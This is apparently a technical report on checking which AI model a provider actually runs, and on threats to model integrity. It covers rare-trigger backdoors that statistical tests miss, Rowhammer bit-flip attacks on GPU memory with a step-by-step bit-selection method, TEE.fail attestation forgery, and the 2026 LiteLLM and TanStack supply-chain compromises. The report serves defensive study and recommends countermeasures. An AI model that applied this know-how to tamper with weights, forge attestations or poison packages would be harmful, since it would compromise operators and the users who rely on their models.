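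The team then tested 31 commercial services from nine providers, all offering versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one gave answers about as far from the real model's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each test cost less than a dollar. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, as the paper discloses, passed every test.

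A failed test does not show that anyone tampered with the model, because the provider may have quantised it to save money or made a mistake in the software that runs it. Only two of the nine providers disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test much less reliable. The test caught quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is little better than the false alarm rate testers often allow. Running the same model on different software could also produce large distances, even with a reputable provider.

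A dishonest provider can weaken the test further by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. The distance is a squared quantity, so if a random 10% of requests go to the cheaper model, the distance falls to 1% of its value for a full swap. The customer would need far more answers to detect the partial swap.

Other methods proposed in 2025 include the rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues, which *DiFR* (2025) describes. The customer requests one answer to each prompt from the provider and typically generates 100 with a trusted copy of the model. The customer then uses the trusted copy to rank the provider's choice of words by how likely the copy would have been to make the same choice. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. Too many unlikely choices suggest a different model. Sending each prompt only once may also make it harder for a provider to recognise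 the test and answer with the genuine model.

*DiFR* has the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number from which software derives its "random" choices. An unaltered copy of the model should then choose nearly the same words, so the checker can compare each word directly. Small rounding differences between machines prevent an exact match. The provider has to cooperate by using the agreed seed.

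These methods are best suited to open models, because the checker needs a trusted copy. For a closed model such as GPT or Claude, a customer can save a set of answers and later use Gao and colleagues' test to compare them with new ones. The test may show that something has changed, but not whether it was the weights, the system prompt or the software, or whether the provider had a good reason. Cryptographic proofs that a provider ran a particular model would be more conclusive, but they are far too slow for large language models. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

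All of these statistical tests would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in 1 of every 100,000 prompts and the customer tests 25 ordinary prompts, the chance that any of them contains the phrase is about 1 in 4,000. Collecting a thousand answers to each prompt instead of ten would not help, because the backdoored model and the original give the same range of answers to prompts without the trigger.

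An attacker who installs the backdoor clumsily may also change the model's other answers, as fine-tuning on code did, and the test might detect this. But the test requires a trusted copy from before the attack to compare against. If the backdoor was already in the weights the developer released, the trusted copy has it too, and the two sets of answers will match.

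## Changes in memory, 2019 to 2026: bit flips and hardware proof of what is running

An honest provider can also run an altered model without knowing it. A signature check covers only the weights file on disk, and a server may answer requests for weeks from the copy it has loaded into memory. If somebody alters that copy, restarting the server reloads the correct weights and erases the evidence of the change.

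The operating system normally stops one program from writing to another's memory. An attack called Rowhammer gets around this by changing data without writing to it, usually one bit at a time.

### What one bit can do

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent E, and ten give a fraction F between 0 and 1,023. Leaving aside the sign and a few special cases, the value is

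2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1,024)

For a weight of 0.5, or 2⁻¹, E is 14 (01110 in binary) and F is 0. If the highest bit of E flips, E becomes 30 (11110) and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. If the lowest bit of the fraction flips, the weight becomes about 0.5005, a change nobody is likely to notice.

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all weights in a typical network. Flipping that bit usually multiplies the weight by 65,536. The weight then has far more effect than the others in its layer, and the error spreads through the rest of the network.

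Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, found in simulation that one such flip in a random weight could make an image classifier useless. They concentrated on a harder target, quantised models with weights of 8 bits or fewer, where no flip can move a weight outside a narrow range. Flipping 100 random bits in a quantised classifier called ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. The researchers therefore searched for the most damaging bits:

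1. For each bit, the attacker calculates how strongly it affects the model's error, using the same mathematics as training.
2. In each layer, the attacker flips the bit with the strongest effect, records the new error and restores the bit.
3. The attacker then flips the bit from the layer where the error rose most, and leaves it flipped.
4. The attacker repeats the search on the damaged model.

Flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 kinds of image. The attacker needs the weights and some sample images, but not the correct labels. The paper relied on earlier Rowhammer research for the physical side of the attack. In practice, an attacker can flip only the weak bits in a particular memory chip, and these may not include the 13 that the attack's search selects.

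### GPUHammer

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. The chip refreshes every row many times a second, but if a program opens one row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a weak cell nearby can flip. The program can cause this even if it only has permission to read its own rows.

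Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They had to open a row of memory at least 12,300 times between refreshes. The memory had a defence that tracked heavily used rows and refreshed their neighbours early, but it could apparently track only 16 rows in each bank, or section, of a chip. Hammering 17 or more rows in turn got past it.

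The attack on a model required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same card, as some cloud services allow. Error correction for the card's memory had to be off. The attacker first found a weak bit in their own share of the memory, then released the piece containing it. A common memory manager immediately gave that piece to the next program that requested memory, which was the victim's model. The attacker still held the neighbouring rows and could hammer them.

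The researchers found eight flips in four banks and tested four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two of the four hit the highest exponent bit, and one of these cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. The other two hit the fraction and had almost no effect. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, though eight attempts were usually enough to ruin a model.

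The demonstrated attack is sabotage rather than hidden manipulation, because an operator would soon notice a classifier that is nearly always wrong. A backdoor would be harder to notice, and *GPUHammer* cites earlier work that planted one using bit flips on ordinary processors. Rehashing the weights in the card's memory, as Sentry does, would reveal either kind of change, but only at the next check.

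### Error-correcting memory and its limits

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. If one bit in a small group flips, the hardware can identify and correct it. If two flip, it can detect the error but not correct it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA urged customers to turn on ECC after the GPUHammer attack.

Lin and colleagues report that ECC on the A6000 slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and took up 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 GB of the card's 48 GB. A service that needs 100 cards without ECC would need roughly 3 to 11 more with it. *GPUBreach* (2026) notes that people who do not share their card, or do not run machine learning on it, may leave ECC off to avoid losing speed and memory.

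*GPUBreach* and two other attacks published in 2026 showed that bit flips can do more than reduce a model's accuracy. These attacks flip bits in a graphics card's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. A changed entry can give the attacker's program access to someone else's memory, or to the page tables themselves. The attacker can then read and rewrite anything in the card's memory, so they could replace a model's weights with values of their choice. One of these attacks, GeForge, went on to take full control of the host computer, according to an account quoted in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026).

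ECC stopped all of these attacks, because they produced too few flips for two to fall close together. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to hammer much harder. Earlier attacks spent most of their time on decoy rows, which they needed to confuse the memory's defence. When a program tried to open the important rows more often, the card merged the repeated requests into one. *GPUThor* avoided this by sending the requests from separate groups of threads to different parts of the row. With ECC off, it produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, and about 378,000 on the RTX A5000.

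At this rate, some flips do fall close together. The table shows what happened on the A6000 with ECC on.

| Flipped bits in the same 16 bytes | Response of the hardware | Opportunity for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects the bit | None |
| Two | Detects the error and stops every program on the card about 10 milliseconds later | Crash the card, or use the corrupted data before it stops |
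| Three | Can mistake the error for a single flip and "correct" a fourth bit | Keep using the corrupted data, since nothing crashes |

Lin and colleagues produced 94 double errors and one triple error in four banks. They could crash the card about once an hour, and estimate that this would cause 5.5 hours of downtime a day on a cloud server. They also took control of the host computer, after spending about four days finding suitable bits. They tested the attack with ECC on only on the A6000, because the provider of the other three models did not let them turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) wrongly says the attack worked with ECC on for all four models.

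NVIDIA issued new guidance in August 2026. According to the summary in OSG (2026), which advises operators of shared research computers, operators should keep ECC on but not treat it as a complete defence. They should also turn on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a card can reach. NVIDIA says that this can "block or substantially limit" a takeover of the host. It is safer to assume only that it substantially limits takeovers, because although the IOMMU blocks the published route that uses double errors, the researchers used their one triple error to take over the host with the IOMMU on.

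Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Keeping untrusted programs off the card is a better defence. Renting a whole card does not guarantee this, because a malicious package or pickle file can run the attack from inside the customer's own account.

Many large models run on data centre cards that use a different type of memory, called HBM. The researchers found no bit flips on the HBM cards they tested. The cards may have better defences, or the researchers may have used the wrong hammering pattern, so the result is encouraging but does not prove that these cards are safe.

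### Confidential computing

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory does not protect against deliberate tampering by whoever runs the server. Confidential computing is designed to stop a rented server's administrators from reading or changing what a customer has loaded into memory. The processor encrypts the customer's part of the memory with a key that never leaves the chip, and blocks access by other software, including the host's operating system.

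Intel's SGX protects part of a program in this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs the customer's own operating system. NVIDIA's version extends this protection to graphics cards. It assigns each card to a single customer's virtual machine, which also rules out GPUHammer's attack on another customer using the same card.

Encrypting memory does not automatically protect the data from being changed. An attacker who changes encrypted data cannot choose what it will decrypt to, but could put back an older encrypted value from the same memory location. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's earlier design for personal computers detected such changes. The server versions dropped this protection as part of a redesign that raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB, which is too small for a large language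 model, to 1 TB.

### Attestation, step by step

A customer still needs evidence that the protection is on and the right software is running, which hardware attestation provides. Suppose a hospital rents a cloud server to run a diagnostic model. It uploads the encrypted weights and keeps the decryption key on its own small server.

1. The processor measures the software. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents and settings. The machine then hashes each further component before running it, and the processor combines this hash with the running value: new value = hash(old value, hash of component). Software can add to this value but cannot reset it, so a malicious component cannot erase the record of its own loading. Secure boot, by contrast, refuses to run unapproved software but need not give anyone else a record of what ran.
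2. The processor signs the measurement. The signed statement also contains a random number that the hospital has just sent, so that the host cannot replay an old statement, and a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. A chain of certificates links the signing key to the processor's manufacturer.
3. The hospital's server checks the statement. It verifies the signature, the certificates and the random number, rejects processors with outdated firmware, and compares the measurement with the expected value. The graphics card provides its own signed statement, which the server checks too.
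4. The hospital's server releases the decryption key. It encrypts this key with the virtual machine's public key, so the host cannot read it on the way. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

If anyone has altered the software, the measurement differs and the hospital withholds the key. The third step is reliable only if the expected value is correct. The hospital has to compute that value from software it has built or reviewed, and update it after every legitimate change. If the approved software has a security flaw, the statement will still be accurate, but an intruder can exploit the flaw after the machine has started.

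A provider could use the same method to show customers which model is answering them. The statistical tests in the previous section could only estimate this. The measured software would have to check the hash of the weights before loading them and also cover the system prompt, and outsiders would have to be able to inspect that software.

### TEE.fail

All of this depends on the processor's signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC showed how to extract such a key from a working Intel server. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the protected area that confidential computing creates.

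The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The researchers placed an interposer, a small circuit board that exposes the electrical signals, between a memory module and the rest of the computer, and recorded the signals with an old logic analyser. The setup cost under $1,000 and was built from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The interposer could capture signals from only one memory channel, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the data they wanted in memory on that channel.

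They could see only encrypted data, but Intel's encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always looks the same. An attacker can use this to recover a private key when the processor signs something. To save time, the signing program first fills a table with precomputed values. It then splits a secret one-time number into pieces and uses each piece to choose an entry from the table. The attacker records each entry's encrypted form as the program writes it, then watches which entries the program reads back. If the program reads the entry at position 11, that piece is 11. With all the pieces, the attacker can calculate the private key from the signature.

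Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a server that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. Intel uses this key to certify a processor's attestations, so they could use it to sign false SGX and TDX attestations on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that one forged attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

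In the hospital's case, a dishonest host could run altered software without protection and send a forged statement with the expected measurement. The hospital would then release the key to the weights. NVIDIA's attestation did not protect the applications that the researchers tested, because the researchers could present a genuine statement from a graphics card in another computer as their own. On AMD's processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, rather than AMD's own attestation key.

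Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short security announcement, repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had said the same about two earlier interposer attacks on older memory. AMD also considers the attack out of scope and, according to the forum post, plans no firmware update. The manufacturers designed these products for data centres, where they expect the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. They also adopted the encryption that the attack exploits in order to support large memories, and Intel has told the researchers that it cannot change this encryption on existing processors with an update.

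The manufacturers' position is consistent, but it doesn't suit everyone who relies on attestation. Some blockchain networks let anybody join with a server at home if its attestation is valid, so the person they distrust has physical access to the server. Wombatech (2025) criticises the "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" of companies that use these products. Some of the networks have begun to check that a processor is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list.

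### Who should pay for it

Confidential computing is most useful to a cloud tenant who has valuable weights or sensitive data and rents from a large provider with guarded buildings. It protects the tenant against remote administrators and intruders in the host's operating system, who far outnumber the people who can install a circuit board unnoticed. The tenant still has to trust the provider's physical security. When an unknown provider offers cheap cards from an unknown address, attestation alone is weak evidence, and the tenant should insist on proof of location or keep the weights elsewhere.

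The slowdown depends on the workload, because data has to be encrypted to cross between the processor and the graphics card. A model that stays on the card and exchanges short messages should slow down less than one that constantly moves data. The tenant can time its own model with the protection on and off before committing. The tenant also has to pay staff to maintain the expected measurements, and can no longer save money by sharing a card.

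The protection is much weaker for a device in public hands, such as a camera or a payment kiosk with a model inside, because the attacker may own the device and can work on it for months. Attestation can still catch people who only replace the software, so it may be worth having if the chip already supports it. The manufacturer should give each device its own key, so that extracting one does not compromise the rest, and should not let a device's attestation alone authorise anything expensive.

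A firm that runs its own servers already controls the building and employs the administrators, so it should start with ECC, the IOMMU and a rule against running untrusted programs on the same cards as important models. A slowdown of up to 10% from ECC is acceptable, since ECC also corrects accidental errors. Confidential computing makes sense for such a firm mainly if one dishonest administrator could do great harm, and then only if somebody else controls the server that releases the keys.

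## 2026: malicious releases from genuine pipelines

In 2026 attackers repeatedly got malicious code into official releases of software that AI developers use. Customers can install such a release as a routine update, so the attacker doesn't need to flip bits in their memory. The affected projects strengthened their release pipelines, but later attackers worked from inside them.

### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

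LiteLLM, a Python library from BerriAI, lets an application switch between language models from different suppliers. Companies often install it alongside their keys for several AI services, so it is an attractive target for thieves.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner for known software flaws. Aqua had disclosed an earlier intrusion on 1 March and then replaced its credentials. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), the replacement took a few days, and Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at the same time. Aqua says the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials as Aqua issued them.

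On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in other projects' pipelines. A tag is a label that its owner can move, so a project that specified an old version by its tag could still receive the new code.

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy to check LiteLLM's own software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, describe three weaknesses that turned this check into a way in:

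- The pipeline did not specify a version of Trivy, so it ran the malicious one.
- All the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
- Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and in container registries.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Neither had a matching release in the project's GitHub repository, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. The malicious code collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code could run even if a program never used LiteLLM. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the package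 caused serious problems on his own computer.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which stops further downloads. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three hours.

The download figures support a longer time than LiteLLM's 40 minutes. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and says LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute. That rate would produce only 68,000 installations of any version in 40 minutes. In 152 minutes it would produce about 258,000, of which the malicious versions would account for 46%. PyPI concludes that between 40% and 50% of installations took the newest version available.

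The damage from the March attack continued for months. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco.

### LiteLLM's repairs

LiteLLM stopped releasing software, replaced its credentials, and hired the security firms Veria Labs and Google's Mandiant to investigate. It also downloaded 20 earlier releases from PyPI and found that the contents of all 20 matched the source code.

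On 30 March LiteLLM published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline, described in Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. Security scans ran in an isolated environment, and a separate repository handled releases. Trusted publishing replaced the stored PyPI token. Once LiteLLM had published a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) under a version number, nobody could reassign that number to a different image.

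LiteLLM also began signing its container images and adding SLSA provenance records. It later restricted final release approval to one account tied to a particular laptop in its office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

These changes dealt with the causes of the March attack. A compromised scanner would find no publishing token to steal, and anyone who uploaded a package directly could not produce the usual records for it. But these protections relied on the genuine pipeline producing only genuine software.

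### May: TanStack and Mistral AI

TanStack's pipeline had no long-lived publishing token to steal, but on 11 May an attacker used the pipeline to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes on npm, the main JavaScript registry. One of the packages, react-router, had 12.7 million downloads a week.

TanStack's postmortem, as summarised in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), describes an attack that combined three weaknesses. In general terms, it worked as follows:

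1. TanStack had a workflow that started automatically when an outsider proposed a change, and ran with more of the project's permissions than an outsider should have. The attacker proposed a change, and the workflow ran the attacker's code.
2. This code put altered files in the project's build cache.
3. The genuine release workflow later loaded those files, so the attacker's code was now running inside it.
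4. The code read the workflow's short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

Neither technique was new. Ultralytics had suffered the same kind of cache poisoning 17 months earlier, and the attacker in the Amazon Q case had read a token from a build machine's memory. TanStack's token was short-lived, but that did not help because the attacker used it immediately.

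Every malicious package had a valid provenance record. Patch Day Alert explains that the records correctly listed TanStack's repository, its main branch and its real release workflow. A user who checked that the package came from the expected source would have accepted it.

SANS Internet Storm Center calls this the first documented npm attack to distribute malware with valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. The Level 3 label is questionable because the poisoned cache broke that level's rule on isolating builds, as one did at Ultralytics. A recipient who sees "Level 3" in a record still relies on someone having configured the workflow correctly.

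TanStack learned of the releases from outsiders. A researcher reported them after about 20 minutes, according to devtake, and the security company Socket phoned the maintainers at around the same time. TanStack acknowledged in its postmortem, "We need monitoring on our own publishes."

The attack was part of a wave that the attackers called "Mini Shai-Hulud". heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that Socket suspects TeamPCP. The malware stole publishing credentials from infected computers, and the attackers used those credentials to infect more packages. By 12 May the wave had affected at least 169 packages and 373 versions, according to Borecraft (2026), although trackers' totals differed.

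One of these packages was mistralai 2.4.6, the official Python package for connecting to the French AI company Mistral AI's models. Its malware started when a program loaded the package. Attackers also altered Mistral's JavaScript packages but made an error, and according to Wiz, the credential-stealing code in those versions did not work.

This wave did not affect LiteLLM, although LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models. LiteLLM explained that its software sends requests to Mistral directly over the internet and does not load the Mistral package. A project with fewer dependencies gives attackers fewer ways in, but its programmers have to write and maintain more code.

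### October: LiteLLM's pipeline signs malware

On 21 October LiteLLM's rebuilt pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, published the company's root-cause analysis two days later. The attack began with a mistake in May:

1. **An unrevoked key.** On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI coding agents. LiteLLM quickly removed the file and listed the keys that it needed to revoke, but never revoked the master key.
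2. **An owner's token.** The system stored a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, with all of that person's permissions. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the system and copy the token. GitHub issues such tokens after the second login check, so the attacker did not have to pass that check again.
3. **More accounts.** The attacker used the owner's access to run workflows that collected other secrets, and obtained the tokens of two engineers.
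4. **A lookalike source.** The attacker tried to make the release repository fetch its code from a malicious repository. Nobody approved this change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the change anyway.
5. **Relaxed approval.** Earlier that week LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release, because it wanted to publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

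Even if the stricter rule had still applied, the office laptop would probably not have protected LiteLLM. Wang acknowledges that somebody with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule. That would have added another suspicious entry to the audit log, but the attacker had already switched off one set of restrictions and nobody had stopped the release.

Early reports gave a different explanation. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reported that LiteLLM initially believed the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, and a server that records responses could record the token too. LiteLLM had seen this happen, so other companies still have reason to check their logs. But Wang's analysis replaces that explanation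 of the attack, and a company that only checked its logs would miss the more important lesson about the unrevoked key.

The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Container images remained available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to the container registry. Several security companies noticed the attack within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00.

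LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, which suggests roughly 235,000 installations from PyPI during the 104 minutes. If the same proportion as in March took the newest version, around 100,000 of those installations would have received the malware. The number of people affected could be quite different, because some downloads may be repeat installations by the same automated systems, and the proportion may have changed since March.

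As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. It looked for cloud credentials, browser passwords and the login files of AI coding tools such as Claude and Codex. About four and a half hours after the malware sent out stolen AWS keys, Wiz saw the attacker testing whether the keys gave access to AI models, which thieves can use at the victim's expense.

LiteLLM has since begun to revoke every token connected with its internal systems. It replaced its signing key on 23 October, and since 15 November it has used Sigstore to sign new releases without a stored key, starting with a development version of 1.111.0. It has also announced a private registry, where paying customers will receive the most serious security fixes before LiteLLM publishes them.

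Revoking old tokens and limiting what the remaining ones can do are stronger fixes for LiteLLM than changing how it signs releases. A new signing method would not prevent another attack like the one in October, because a stolen signing key did not cause it.

### Who could have noticed the hyphen?

The build records for the October container image list the source repository as Berri-AI/litellm, but the genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm. The extra hyphen showed that the pipeline had used the wrong source, and this evidence existed before most victims installed the image.

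An ordinary user would have been unlikely to find it. Someone installing LiteLLM from PyPI doesn't see the build records for its container image, and even someone who did could easily overlook a hyphen. Software would have detected the difference if someone had entered the correct name beforehand.

An enterprise could have set up its own servers to compare the names before starting an image, but they would have had to read the right field. LiteLLM runs its release workflow in one repository and fetches the program's source from another, so checking only the workflow's repository would not reveal a problem.

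The signature check that LiteLLM now recommends in its *Docker Image Security Guide* confirms that the signature came from the official release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. In October the attacker ran that official workflow after changing the instructions inside it, so the new check would probably not catch the same attack.

PyPI faces a similar difficulty, because the workflow that uploaded LiteLLM's package was the genuine one. PyPI could also require each project to declare its source repository, and reject any release whose record listed a different one. But the attacker controlled the workflow and could try to falsify that field, so the build platform would have to record the source independently.

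LiteLLM was in the best position to make the comparison, but it needed to do so outside the pipeline that the attacker had changed. It could run the check on a separate system, under an account that the owner's token cannot control, and publish a release only after the check passes.

Comparing a package with its source code can also reveal a malicious release. menow.fr's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* notes that the official source for that version did not contain the malicious files. Reading the source alone would therefore have missed the added start-up files, but comparing it with the package would have shown them. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an analysis of the March attack, also treats such a mismatch as a warning sign. The comparison is harder for software that a pipeline compiles, because the package contains many files that the source does not. But a new file that runs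 whenever Python starts would still deserve attention.

### Seven controls against three attacks

The table shows whether each control could have protected a user or stopped the release. It assumes that users who delay adoption wait three days, and that users who pin versions had already chosen a clean one. Pinning a version means installing only that version until somebody deliberately changes it.

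| Control | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Only if users required a signature and the thieves could not reach the key | No, the signatures were genuine | No, the pipeline signed the malware |
| Provenance | Only if users rejected packages without a record | No, the record was accurate | Only if somebody checked the source it named |
| Comparison with expected source | Yes, GitHub had no matching release | No, the repository was the right one | Yes |
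| Pinned versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delayed adoption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate approval | No, the attackers uploaded directly | Possibly, if the token was useless without approval | No, the owner's token could remove it |
| Revocation of exposed keys | Probably, if Aqua had revoked them all at once | No, the attacker used a new token | Yes, if LiteLLM had revoked the key in May |

Pinning versions and delaying adoption are the only controls that would have worked in all three cases. They don't depend on the supplier's pipeline, because users avoid the release until somebody else has found the problem.

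Pinning has to include a hash because a version tag can be moved to different code, as the Trivy attackers did. A hash changes when the code does. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency. A list of version numbers alone, which one common Python command produces, is not enough. LiteLLM's own container image pinned its dependencies and was unaffected in March.

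Developers also have to update pinned versions eventually. A lock file created at noon on 21 October could have recorded the hash of LiteLLM 1.107.0, which contained malware, and every later installation from that file would then have accepted the malware because its hash matched. Waiting a few days before pinning a new version largely removes this risk.

Delaying adoption also carries a risk, since the newest version may fix a serious flaw. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed one in the code that checks users' keys, and a company that waited three days to install the fix would have remained vulnerable during that time. PyPI therefore recommends exempting security updates from the delay. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, do this by default.

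Waiting to install new releases protects users only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. In March the first alarm came from McMahon, who had run the package. In October security companies found the problem within minutes by examining new releases, which suggests that a delay can work even if no users install a release early. An attacker could respond by writing code that does nothing suspicious for the first week. Such code would be harder to discover by running it, though a scanner might still recognise it.

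In October, a separate approval requirement initially stopped the attacker's first change, but it failed because the same stolen token could switch the requirement off. A company that wants two people to approve each release therefore needs two people to approve any change to that rule. For TanStack, an approval requirement could have made it harder to publish 84 versions in six minutes, but the attacker's files might still have entered the next release that a person approved.

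### The case for keeping provenance records

Defenders of provenance records say they are still worthwhile because they make unusual releases easier to detect and investigate, even though the records for TanStack were valid and those for LiteLLM did not stop the October release. PyPI says its attestations let users see when somebody has published a release outside the usual workflow, which is likely to attract more scrutiny. The March packages would have stood out in this way if LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations.

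The records also narrow the search after an attack, as they did for Ultralytics. TanStack's investigators knew the malicious packages had come through the genuine release workflow, so they could focus on how the attacker got inside it. In October, the wrong repository name pointed directly to the altered source.

The evidence that provenance sped up detection is weaker. Security companies found the October release within six minutes, but they routinely scan new packages for suspicious code, which alone could explain the speed. McMahon found the March malware because it disrupted his computer. The provenance records were most useful once someone had a reason to check them.

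If users don't require provenance, an attacker with a stolen token can publish from anywhere. Requiring a provenance record forces the attacker to get into the real pipeline, where they may leave traces or fail to pass an approval. The TanStack and October attacks show that some attackers can get in, but it takes more work than copying a token.

### New rules and tools at the registries

The registries tightened their login rules before 2026. PyPI has required a second login check for publishers since the beginning of 2024. In December 2025, npm revoked its older type of publishing token, which could remain valid indefinitely. These changes make stolen passwords and forgotten tokens less useful to an attacker, but the TanStack attacker did not need either.

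PyPI's changes in 2026 focus on stopping downloads sooner. It now quarantines a package automatically, blocking it without waiting for an administrator, when malware reports carry enough weight. Reports from researchers PyPI trusts count for more. The system quarantined malicious versions of telnyx, a library for a telephone and messaging service. Attackers published them in the same campaign as the malicious LiteLLM releases.

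The first report on telnyx arrived after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the quarantine followed almost two hours later. This response was slower than the one for LiteLLM, which an administrator quarantined 1 hour and 12 minutes after its first report. In October, the LiteLLM package also remained available for more than an hour and a half after security companies had noticed it.

Faster quarantine creates a risk that someone could use false reports to block a competitor's package or an urgent security fix. Giving more weight to trusted reporters reduces this risk but makes their accounts more valuable to an attacker.

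Python's installation tools are making delayed adoption easier. uv already lets users exclude anything published in the last few days. According to PyPI's report, version 26.1 of pip, due in April, will have the same kind of setting. Users have to turn it on, so it does not protect anyone who keeps the default settings.

PyPI recommends that publishers use trusted publishing and require a human review before each release, but it does not mandate either. A mandate would be hard on the many projects with only one maintainer. PyPI could reasonably begin by requiring both for the most popular packages, where one malicious release can reach a hundred thousand machines within hours.

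### What an affected enterprise has to do

An enterprise that may have installed a malicious release first has to find every copy. Checking only the software its programmers chose could miss copies of LiteLLM that another package installed as a dependency. In March LiteLLM published scripts that searched the logs of automated builds for the two malicious versions. An enterprise with bills of materials can also search those, provided they list what it actually installed.

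A deployment file may request a container image by the label "latest", which pointed to the malicious version for part of 21 October and to a clean one before and after. Staff therefore have to compare the hash of the image that ran with the hashes LiteLLM published. Their checks also have to cover temporary build machines that no longer exist, since malware could have copied secrets from them before they shut down.

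The enterprise should then disconnect the affected machines and avoid running Python on them. This includes pip, the tool most programmers would use to remove a Python package, because in October starting pip also started the malware. LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files with operating system commands, stop the background process and then rebuild the environment, preferably from scratch, with version 1.106.2. It also warned that not finding the files does not prove that a machine is clean.

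Rebuilding is safer than removing the package because the malware could download and run further code. A backup is suitable only if it predates the infection. The enterprise also has to correct the lock file or image label that brought in the malicious version, or the next automated build may install it again.

Stolen credentials can still be used after the infected machine is cleaned, so the enterprise has to revoke every key, password and token that the malware could have read, and issue new ones from a computer it trusts. After the TanStack attack, Socket recommended starting with npm publishing tokens, followed by GitHub access, AWS credentials, tokens for password stores, and server cluster credentials. Publishing tokens come first because a thief can use them to infect other people's computers.

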